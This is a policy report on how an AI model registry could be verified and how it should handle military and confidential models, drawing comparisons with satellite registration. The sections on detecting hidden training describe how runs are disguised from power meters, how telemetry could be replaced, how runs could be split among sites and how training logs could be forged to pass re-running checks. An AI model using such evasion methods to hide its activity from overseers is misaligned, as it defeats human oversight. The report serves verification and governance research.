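A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 percent error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the periods into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. They also tried eight general ways of disguising a run. The combined test caught 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise within a day. In a small experiment on a real chip, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard.

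These results are encouraging, but nobody has repeated them at a working data center. The method detects a rhythm that some other kinds of computing share, and it doesn't reveal how large the run is or whose model it is training. An owner might also install equipment that smooths a site's power draw to protect the grid, and this could hide the rhythm from a meter outside the site.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used real hardware in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the signal in five-second stretches while the chip ran seventeen AI models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Their software distinguished between training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of four disguises that were new to it. Under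 the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, rising to at least 98 percent after the researchers added a special rule. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Chips also measure their own power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these built-in readings, which can be collected without added overhead, to detect hidden training. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method averaged 98 percent accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise but only 43 percent on the hardest. The operator also controls the software that reports the readings and could replace them with old ones. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but the inspector needs permission to enter the site.

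### Who bought the chips, and who rented them?

Sales figures give a rough total for the world's AI computing capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate that the chips sold by January 2026 had the capacity of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch based the estimate on companies' financial reports and analysts' figures. Such a total doesn't show where the chips are, but it shows how much computing a complete list of sites should add up to, and Epoch uses one to estimate its own coverage.

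Working out who uses the chips is harder, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million, with a range of 1.01 to 2.55 million. OpenAI's range is narrower because the company had published its power use, which tripled each year to reach 1.9 GW. Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power, let alone how many models each was training.

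Cloud providers already record each customer's chip type, hours of use, network connections and power draw, because they need these for billing and detecting fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and classes these records as usable today. There are also few companies to ask. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

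Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and warn officials when the total neared a threshold. The provider would not have to look at the customer's data or code. With the chips in the example above, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a warning might come at 3 or 4 million. The warning would only give officials a reason to ask questions, since a customer could use as many hours on inference. Providers would also have to verify who their customers are and who owns them, much as banks do, because a developer could otherwise rent under several names.

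President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have used providers in this way. It covered owners of clusters that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is the capacity of the 150 MW site. The government never finalized its detailed reporting rules, and nobody tested the reports against a customer with something to hide, so Ansari seems generous in thinking the order showed that such reporting was feasible.

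Provider records have two serious gaps. Nobody sees the total if a developer spreads its work over several providers. And Google, Meta and SpaceX train models on their own hardware, so they keep the very records that officials would use to check them.

### What tests of a released model reveal

Once a model is public, anyone can repeat the tests in its filing. Their scores may differ from the developer's because the developer used other tools or let the model reason for longer, so a difference doesn't prove that the developer lied. But a large difference would be hard to explain if they tested the model under the conditions stated in the filing.

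Outsiders can also use a model's test scores to estimate roughly how much computation went into training it. As Epoch AI describes the method, researchers plot scores against training computation for models where both are known, then read off the value for the model in question. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but some miss by much more. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Epoch doesn't use this method for models that reason at length before answering, because the extra computation during use raises their scores, and this excludes many of the models that are most important for a registry to check.

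Epoch expects an estimate it labels "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31, each with 90 percent probability. Its 2025 estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, labeled "speculative". Taken literally, that label allows anything from 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, from well below the EU's threshold to well above California's. Better estimates often rely on the developer's own statements. The one for Grok-3, labeled "high-precision", draws partly on what Musk and xAI chose to say.

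There is a more useful check for officials who can see the whole filing. For many language models, training computation is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. A filing that listed the same parameters and compute but much less data would be inconsistent. Officials could also compare the compute with the number of chips and the length of the run. A dishonest developer could invent figures that agree, but it would have to falsify several fields, and bills or access logs might contradict any of them.

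None of this works on a model that the developer keeps to itself.

### People on the inside

Employees can reveal things that meters can't measure, including the purpose of a computing run and whether the company left it out of its filing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programs one of the few checks that governments could set up now. They suggest limiting these programs to violations of the agreed rules and keeping reports from the public, so that employees can report a breach without publishing trade secrets.

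Nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work. A large training run involves many people, and each is a possible witness, but a company might tell only a few loyal employees what the run was for. Companies can also punish those who speak. Baker and colleagues cite cases in which AI companies suppressed whistleblowers, and a government that was itself breaking the rules could do worse. Interviews with staff can also fail because some people lie well. Intelligence agencies can investigate without anyone's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence.

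A tip is probably most useful as a reason to investigate. If an engineer reports a secret training run, officials can compare the reported dates with the cloud provider's records and the site's power use.

### Checks that need the developer's help

Baker and colleagues separate two problems: confirming that the computing a developer declared took place as described, and making sure that the developer did no undeclared large-scale computing. Accounting for a site's total capacity links the two. If a site could have performed 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days and the developer declares a run of 10<sup>26</sup>, inspectors would want evidence of what the chips did with the other two thirds of that capacity.

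The available methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could confirm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number and type of chips at a site | Proposed for AI; needs little new technology |
| Signed training records | That nobody changed the record afterward | Prototype for small tasks |
| Partial re-running | That declared training took place | Tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
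| External power sensor | Training or inference | Test on one real chip; whole sites only in simulation |
| Tamper-resistant counter on each chip | Total computation | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That the declared data and steps produced the model | Early prototypes; too costly for large models |

Inspectors could count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that sites with too few for a large run could then be exempt from further monitoring, but acknowledges that this exemption becomes risky if developers learn to combine many small sites.

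The outside auditors that six American companies have promised to hire could do much of the routine work by comparing filings with contracts, bills and logs. California's SB 53 leaves developers to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, recommends that the state build more capacity for such checks. But an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show cannot find a training run that the company left out of its filings. Records from the electricity supplier or cloud provider would help, because the developer doesn't write them.

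*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs a training job itself and records a fingerprint of the data, the settings and the finished model. It then signs the whole record so that anyone can detect later changes. The prototype handles fairly simple tasks with tables and images. A developer could still train a model elsewhere and never submit it.

Inspectors can test whether the log is true by re-running parts of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the results. If a developer has falsified 5 percent of the intervals and the inspector checks 60, the chance of catching at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 percent. In a log of 10,000 intervals, those 60 are only 0.6 percent of the work. For a run of 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>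 FLOP, repeating them would still take 1,000 chips nearly eight weeks, so inspectors would need their own substantial cluster, which the developer would have to trust with its model and data.

The calculation also assumes that checking a false interval will reveal that it is false. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have found ways to construct logs that pass an earlier version of this check with less work than honest training takes. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional re-running with quick fingerprints of how the model behaves as it learns. They report that this adds little work for the developer on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models.

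Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a developer show that it followed the declared steps without revealing its data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving this is much harder for training than for inference because training is long, partly random and far more complex. Current proof systems are too resource-intensive for routine use on large models, according to *OVIG* (2026), and secure hardware, which can verify the software running on it, remains open to some attacks.

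Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but software can access those counters, and engineers designed them to find faults rather than to resist cheating. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A registry that opened in 2027 would lack them for most of its first decade.

Refusing a check can be informative. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and that AI rules could make refusal itself a violation.

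### How does this compare with tracking satellites?

Anyone with the right equipment can track a satellite without permission. A large data center is also easy to see, and outsiders get more warning of it because construction takes many months, while a launch takes minutes. But a registry for AI would list training runs or models, which outsiders can't see.

Satellites also stay visible for longer than training runs. Observers could identify Prowler about twenty years after its launch because it was still in orbit. A training run may last two or three months and leaves nothing to photograph. Old satellite images can show when a building opened, but not what its chips were used for at a given time. The only evidence of that is in logs, bills, stored copies of the model and people's memories, and the developer controls most of these. If officials want independent evidence of a run, someone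 has to collect it while the run is happening.

The purpose of a satellite or an AI model is hard for outsiders to infer. An orbit can hint at whether a satellite takes pictures or relays signals, and cooling equipment can hint at whether a building holds AI chips. With a good meter at the site, inspectors might be able to tell which of two activities is going on inside, which trackers often can't do for a satellite. They would not learn whether the model was for writing software or planning air strikes.

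### Do the largest runs still need conspicuous sites?

Supporters of monitoring argue that it doesn't have to find every computer. The largest runs need enormous numbers of chips, which few companies can afford and nobody can easily hide. Using the figures from the earlier example, a developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need:

| Size of run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | about 3,200 | 5 MW |
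| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | about 32,000 | 48 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | about 320,000 | 480 MW |

The argument is sound for the last row. Epoch's figures for 99 sites imply an average of about 200 MW each, so a 480 MW site would stand out even among AI data centers. The argument is doubtful for the middle row, because the Federation of American Scientists concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW on the grounds that smaller ones may go unnoticed in ordinary buildings. It fails at the EU's threshold, because outsiders have little chance of finding every 5 MW computer room.

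More efficient training makes this worse, because capable models then need less compute and can be trained at smaller sites. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, so some of the year's best models could have been trained at a site of under 50 MW. Newer chips also do more computing per watt than the H100s in the example.

Developers can also split a training run among several sites, none of which stands out. Doing so leaves other traces, such as contracts, heavy data traffic and more people who know about the project. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* discusses 2025 work by Seferis and Fist, who argue that officials could detect a run split among providers if each provider could recognize training on its own machines. That again depends on the providers' cooperation, and on software that has so far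 done badly against the disguises that are hardest to detect.

Training runs can also go unnoticed at large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a run of any given size takes up a shrinking share of the largest site. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 3 percent of Colossus 2 for 90 days, or the whole site for less than three days. The location of Colossus 2 is public, but only its owner and its customers would know that the run had happened.

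## How should a registry treat military and confidential models?

A registry should probably keep military uses confidential but still list the models. The best-documented military models are versions of commercial products, which their developers can register like any others. For a model that a state builds only for its own forces, a realistic minimum is a short public entry naming the responsible body and a fuller one for cleared reviewers in the same country. Current laws require less. The EU's rules exclude purely military AI, and China's don't cover models that the public can't use.

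### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export control, a dual-use product is one that both civilians and armed forces can use. McKernon and colleagues mention the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use products. In AI policy, the term often means a civilian model whose abilities could cause serious harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "dual-use foundation model" in this sense. Its examples included models that would make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, and a model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

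A model that drafts an army's routine letters is dual-use only in the export-control sense, and a biology model that no army has used may be dual-use only in the sense of Biden's order. But a single commercial model can be dual-use in both senses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and news outlets soon reported that both the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. A model that can find software flaws for people to repair can also find them for attackers to exploit.

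The two meanings of "dual-use" have opposite implications for a registry. Dangerous abilities are a reason to file more, and McKernon and colleagues would lower the compute threshold for models that have them, whereas military customers are the usual reason to file less. A law that treated "dual-use models" as a single category would leave it unclear how to handle Mythos.

### Claude and the Pentagon

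The fullest public account of how a military uses a commercial model comes from a lawsuit. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since November 2024, at first through the software company Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the department awarded Anthropic an agreement that July worth up to $200 million over two years.

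Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without those limits.

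After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formalized the supply-chain designation in early March. No American company had received one before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about the result. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full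 court will probably rehear it.

Supporters of the Pentagon think the case is about control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a military can't plan operations around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

### Where does the military model begin?

In this dispute, it is hard to say which version of Claude is the military one. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov, which seems the obvious candidate, to all three branches of the federal government, including Congress and the courts. Defense contractors also build Claude into their own products to varying degrees.

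Claude Gov and the commercial Claude would need separate entries because their safeguards differ. The commercial version's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

Asking the developer about military use would not help much. According to the California court, Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, and it can't change a model or shut it down after delivery. The two prohibitions existed only in writing. An Anthropic executive once questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, and the department later cited this as a sign of hostility. Since a developer doesn't know how the military uses its model and may suffer for asking, the department would have to report its own uses.

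The government does not seem to have had a good list either. Three days after Trump's order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies" on Claude and look for alternatives. The Defense Department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a press report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems". A confidential record of which systems ran on which models would have saved officials some of this work.

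### What current laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (text from ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws). The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a company. The Act's preamble applies it "if, and insofar as" the purpose is military (DATUREX, *Recital 24*). A company that sells the same system to an army and a hospital must therefore still comply with the Act, although the army's own use is excluded.

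A general-purpose model like the commercial Claude would still need an EU notification even if every European army used it. It is less clear whether a model built for a single defense ministry would need one. The Act's military exclusion refers to AI *systems*, while general-purpose *models* have separate rules. But the same article leaves national security to the member states, which would probably exempt such a model.

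The boundary between armies and police is also unclear. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis, points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. It finds that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law, so a court could still narrow it.

California's SB 53 has no general exemption for defense suppliers. Developers may redact their published documents to protect national security, trade secrets or cybersecurity. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. However, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a defense contract might override some of its duties.

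Biden's order required reports from companies, so it would not have covered a model that a military laboratory trained for itself. Congress could still add or remove a defense exemption in any of the three proposals now before it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. They don't cover organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so the Chinese military doesn't need an exemption.

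### Would states join without an exemption?

The best argument for exempting military models is that states would otherwise refuse to join. The Registration Convention seems to be only weak evidence against this. It has no military exemption, and the United States, Russia and China all joined, but it requires little information and gives nobody the authority to verify it. An AI registry that required test results and access for inspectors would demand much more of states.

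The Anthropic dispute supports this argument. The US government cut off a supplier over two contractual limits that the supplier had no technical means of enforcing, so it is very unlikely to let a foreign inspector examine its military models. An exemption might also make the rest of the registry more accurate, because a government that can legally leave a model out has no need to misdescribe it, in the way that a satellite might be registered as debris.

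The case against exempting military models is that the registry could miss the most dangerous ones. A military may want a model specifically to attack computer networks, and may not want safeguards that interrupt it. If a thief stole the weights, or the model escaped its operators' control, civilians would be in as much danger as from a commercial model. A developer could also delay registering a new model by signing a small defense contract for it and calling it exclusively military until its public release.

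An exemption would also cost more for models than for satellites, because outsiders have no way to track a hidden model.

The case for exemption is strong for an international registry, where a state would be informing its rivals. It is much weaker for a national registry, because a government can order its defense ministry to file with another government office without telling anyone abroad.

### Four designs

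| Design | What others learn | Closest satellite precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | Governments that consider military satellites "deniable" | Lawful gaps look the same as breaches |
| Bare entry | That a model exists, and who is responsible | American satellites with a "USA" number and a catch-all function | No information about danger |
| Classified part | Cleared reviewers learn a lot, the public very little | Possibly China's national registry | Reviewers may lack independence |
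| Delayed publication | The basic facts, years later | USA 72, registered after 24 years | Too late to prevent harm |

**Full exemption** is simple, but it would make a model registry's coverage impossible to measure, since nobody could say how many models were exempt. The Convention never offered a full exemption, so the effect one would have on satellite registration is hard to judge.

**A bare entry** is roughly what states already file for military satellites, so it is probably the most an international registry could expect. Its main use is to show who is responsible when a satellite causes damage. For a model, the equivalent use would be to identify the owner of stolen weights. If the entry included a fingerprint of the weights, investigators could match unaltered files to it, and the fingerprint would reveal nothing about what the model does.

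Even if entries give few details, a rival could count a ministry's new entries each year to estimate the pace of its program. A ministry that could not accept this might publish only a total every few years and put the individual entries in a classified part of the registry.

**A classified part** of the registry would address the most likely reason satellite entries are empty, which is that the UN publishes what it receives, so allies, rivals and the public all see the same entry. Some evidence suggests that governments record more when fewer people can see the records. China's own rules, for instance, call for fuller satellite records than it sends to the UN. McKernon and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for nuclear material, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of quantities and locations, with access mostly limited to its authorized staff and member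 states.

Reviewers would need security clearance, which could take a long time to get. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Reviewers would also need some independence from the ministry whose models they reviewed. A department that treated a supplier's public criticism as a security risk might not tolerate criticism from a reviewer it employed, so it would be safer to place reviewers in an office that answered to the legislature.

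How well the military can evaluate these models is disputed. Government lawyers argued in July 2026 that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department can't evaluate them, as Fortune (2026) reported. One of the appeals judges called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the California court record shows that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it. The department could file those results with the registry if the tests are good, and if they aren't, that is a reason to have someone else evaluate the models.

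**Delayed publication** has a poor record with satellites, mostly because nobody set a date. A delay for models could be fairly short, since the best open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A three-year-old test score would be of little use to an enemy, but a flaw found in the first year would still be there in the fourth, because a delivered Claude model doesn't change until the department replaces it. The registry could therefore publish the basic facts after, say, three years, and the weaknesses only after the model is retired. Publication should be automatic unless an official renews the secrecy in writing.

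These designs work better together than alone. The commercial Claude would have an ordinary entry. Claude Gov would have a short public entry naming Anthropic and the model it came from, and the classified part of the registry would hold its safeguards, its test results and the department's account of its uses. A model that the department trained for itself would have a minimal public entry and a classified one. These designs would not detect a model that a government hid from its own registry.

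### How the EU restricts entries

The EU has already written rules for a non-public section of its database of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Operators of critical infrastructure register their systems at national level instead.

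The provider of such a system fills in seven of the thirteen fields in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. It gives its name and contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the countries where the system is available. It leaves out what data the system uses, how the system works, its safety certificates and its instructions for use. Public authorities that use the system leave out the summaries of their assessments of its effects on rights and privacy. A provider that has decided its system isn't high-risk doesn't have to state which legal condition it relied on.

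Keeping the purpose field is a good choice, since that is where satellite filings give the least detail. But the EU's rules hide the entry from the public and also shorten it for the officials who may read it. Those officials can see what a system is for, but the entry contains almost nothing that would help them verify it. A classified section for frontier models should hold more than the public entry. The EU's rules are also untested, because the duties for these systems don't apply until December 2, 2027, according to Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*.

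### Trade secrets and theft

A company may have good non-military reasons for confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists trade secrets, national security and classified information as separate interests. A registry should also keep them separate because they need different protection.

A trade secret stays protected when a company shows it to an official who keeps it confidential. Courts in European competition cases use "confidentiality rings", whose members may read a company's documents but not share them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests these rings as a model for showing sensitive AI information to regulators. Margoni and King (2026) note that the protection of trade secrets under the AI Act has exceptions for lawful disclosure and the public interest.

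Hackers can steal a file even from an honest, discreet official, so the only sure protection against theft is not to collect the file. Military secrecy is a different problem, because the government itself holds the secret and may be keeping it from another government.

McKernon and colleagues list the kinds of information that could be hazardous to publish. Sorted by who could exploit them, the main fields might be handled like this:

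| Field | Who could exploit it | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, release status | Hardly anyone | Public entry |
| Size and training computation | Rivals, who might race to catch up | Confidential entry, public after a year or two |
| Training methods and data sources | Rivals, who could copy them | With the developer until officials ask |
| People with access to the weights | Thieves and foreign spies | With the developer |
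| Data center used for each run | Thieves and saboteurs | Confidential entry |
| Dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards | Criminals | Summary in the confidential entry, details with the developer |

Outsiders can already find many large data centers, so the part to protect is which model is inside.

Test results are the hardest field to handle. The EU's chemicals registry publishes a substance's hazard classification but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential, so the public learns of the danger without learning how to make the substance. With a model, a precise description of the danger can be enough to let someone cause harm. For example, officials need to see a prompt that gets past the safeguards as evidence, but a criminal could use the same prompt. The registry could record that a model failed a test and how badly, and leave the prompt with the developer.

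Companies that also supply the military will be tempted to claim the strongest confidentiality protection for everything they submit. A developer worried about a copyright suit might claim that its training data is a defense secret. California's rule on redactions suggests a remedy. The developer would have to state whether it left each blank field empty for commercial, security or military reasons, and the defense ministry would have to confirm any military claim.

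## What makes companies and states file?

Satellite operators give their governments data because they need a license, and governments hurry to file with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) because filing early helps them secure radio frequencies. States gain very little from filing with the UN Register, and the Registration Convention has no penalty for leaving a satellite out. AI laws do have penalties, but a fine can only deter omissions that somebody might discover. Rules that stopped customers and cloud providers from dealing with unregistered developers would probably do more. Getting the United States and China to report their developers' unreleased models to each other would be much harder, because those are the models each most wants to hide.

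### What does a state gain by registering a satellite?

Under the treaties in UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (2008), a state that enters a satellite in its own registry secures jurisdiction over it and the right to get it back, which are the main legal benefits of registration. It gains little more by sending the details to the UN.

A state that does not launch satellites has even less reason to join the Convention. In *The Registration Convention* (2003), the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk plays devil's advocate and finds only a "rather meagre incentive" to join. Members can formally protest when another member fails to file, but there are no sanctions. They can also ask for help identifying an object that has damaged their property, but other members only have to help as far as feasible, on terms the states could have agreed without the Convention.

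The Convention has still grown from 44 parties in 2003 to 78. Some governments told UNOOSA that they were writing space laws to attract investors, and that these laws would prepare them to join the UN treaties. Officials also said that companies like the "prestige and publicity" of having their satellites registered, which may be true, but the study didn't interview any companies.

### Does registering a satellite make a state liable?

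A State's legal liability for damage caused by a satellite doesn't depend on whether the satellite is registered. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the launching State is liable, and the definition of a launching State doesn't mention registration. The launching State must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft even if it did nothing wrong, but it must pay for damage to another country's satellite in space only if it was at fault. If there are several launching States, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

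Leaving a satellite unregistered therefore doesn't remove the liability, and could extend it. A victim normally has one year after the damage to make a claim. If the victim can't identify the launching State, the year starts only when the victim learns, or reasonably should have learned, who was responsible.

Governments still have some reason to worry about registering satellites. Only a launching State can be the State of registry, so a state that registers a satellite comes close to admitting that it is liable for damage the satellite causes. Victims can also use the entry to find out which state to claim against. A government whose company bought a satellite already in orbit may prefer to leave open whether it is liable.

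In the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003), the Netherlands denied being the launching State of NSS-6 and NSS-7, the two communications satellites that New Skies took over in orbit, for the purposes of either registration or liability. But it also claimed jurisdiction and control over them. That claim is odd because the Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction to the state whose registry lists the object, and the Dutch note mentions no such entry.

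The satellite NSS-7 was never in the UN Register while it operated. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles* (2024) records that it moved to a disposal orbit in January 2024, almost 22 years after launch. By then it was in the Dutch national registry, but the UN still listed it as unregistered.

There is little sign that this hurt the satellites' owner. In *Market access for NSS-6 at 169.5 W.L* (2019), the FCC, the American communications regulator, granted NSS-6 access to the American market more than sixteen years after launch, although the satellite had been missing from the UN Register for at least fifteen of those years. The FCC's *Revision of Permitted List Entry for the NSS-7 Satellite* (2002) shows that the regulator had put NSS-7 on its list of permitted satellites in May 2002. This is weaker evidence, because NSS-7 had launched only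 six weeks earlier, too recently to expect a UN filing.

### Why the ITU receives too many filings

The ITU is the UN agency through which governments coordinate their use of radio frequencies. Its procedure for a new satellite system works roughly like this:

1. The operator asks a government to file on its behalf. Since August 2018, these filings have gone through an online system, according to the ITU's *e-Submission of Satellite Network Filings*.
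2. The government announces the system through an "advance publication", or goes straight to a "coordination request" if the system could interfere with others. The request gives the planned frequencies and orbits, and its date determines the system's priority.
3. The government negotiates with those that filed earlier and whose systems might suffer interference.
4. It sends the ITU a "notification" of the frequencies it will use. If they pass the ITU's examination, the ITU records them, which gives the system international recognition.
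5. The operator must have a first satellite in orbit within seven years of the filing.

New Space Economy, a trade website, describes the filing system as first come, first served, rewarding fast filing over readiness to launch. An early filer doesn't own the frequencies, but later filers have to work around it. A company that may want a constellation in ten years therefore has good reason to file now, and to ask for more satellites than it expects to need.

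By November 2025, governments had filed for about 1.8 million satellites, according to an informal ITU figure reported in *SNIFFLES* (Indermuehle and Lourenço, 2026). That is about 80 times the number launched since 1957. At the 2025 launch rate, it would take 400 years to put them all in orbit.

Rwanda filed for 337,320 satellites, PolicyTracker reports. None has flown, and Rwanda can't launch satellites itself. SpaceX has also filed through several countries, including for 29,998 satellites through Tonga in 2023. In the last week of December 2025, China filed for roughly 203,000 more. *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) attributes 193,428 of these to a single new organization, which split them equally between two constellations. China may intend to launch some of them, but *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* (Cheng and Ma, 2026) notes that the filings must still pass a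 technical review and meet launch deadlines.

A radio conference in 2019 introduced those deadlines for large constellations. Advanced Television describes the first, which requires a tenth of the satellites to be in orbit within two years of the end of the seven-year period. For each of the two Chinese constellations, the full schedule would be:

| Time after filing | Required in orbit | Satellites | Date |
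|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | A first satellite | 1 | December 2032 |
| 9 years | 10 percent | 9,672 | December 2034 |
| 12 years | 50 percent | 48,357 | December 2037 |
| 14 years | 100 percent | 96,714 | December 2039 |

An operator that misses a milestone keeps its priority for a smaller constellation. At the 10 percent stage, the constellation is limited to ten times the number of satellites in orbit, so an operator with 100 satellites in December 2034 could keep a filing for 1,000. The ITU can be flexible about its deadlines. Space Intel Report says the ITU gave Open Cosmos more time but halved the size of its constellation.

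These rules should eventually remove many of the imaginary satellites, but a speculative filing made in 2025 can hold its place until 2032 without a launch. Indermuehle and Lourenço note that the ITU relies on coordination between governments and has no direct powers of enforcement. But it has an advantage over the UN Register, because it grants a priority that governments want and can threaten to take that priority away.

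Governments have filed with the ITU for more than a million satellites that may never exist, while by most counts about a tenth of the satellites they have launched are missing from the UN Register. If limits on AI development ever gave each country or company a quota, and early registration helped secure a share, developers would likewise register training runs they had no firm plans to start. A notice that expired after six months would limit this much better than one that lasted seven years.

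### Licenses and market access

A government has the most power over an operator before launch, when the operator still needs a license. Dempsey's *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities* lists protecting the treasury from liability as one reason states license private operators. Liability can therefore make a government reluctant to register a doubtful satellite but eager to collect information about its own companies' satellites.

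Nearly two thirds of the governments in UNOOSA's study had national space laws. Many check an operator's finances and insurance before granting a license, and some require proof that the operator has ITU frequencies. A few have a single office for licenses, ITU filings and registration, so the official who reviews the license also knows what information must go in the registry. Some governments also regulate the sale of satellites already in orbit. In one country, the seller must supply a letter from the buyer promising that the buyer's state will register the satellite and tell the UN.

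But a license doesn't guarantee accurate data. One registration office told UNOOSA that it could ask operators questions but had no power to inspect satellites or verify the information operators provided.

Launch contracts can also require registration. *Lost in Space*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, cites a clause in SpaceX's Falcon 9 contract. The post proposes that the state providing the launch should have to register the satellite unless another launching State agrees to. Under that rule, France would have told Arianespace to demand registration of NSS-6 from Lockheed Martin, which had bought the launch. Lockheed would have passed the demand to New Skies, which would have needed a promise from the Netherlands before signing. Each of them would have had a reason to settle registration early.

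An amendment to the Convention would give France and other launch states a new duty, but it would bind only the states that accept it, so they could refuse. The post therefore suggests a UN recommendation, which would be easier to adopt, though states could also ignore it more easily.

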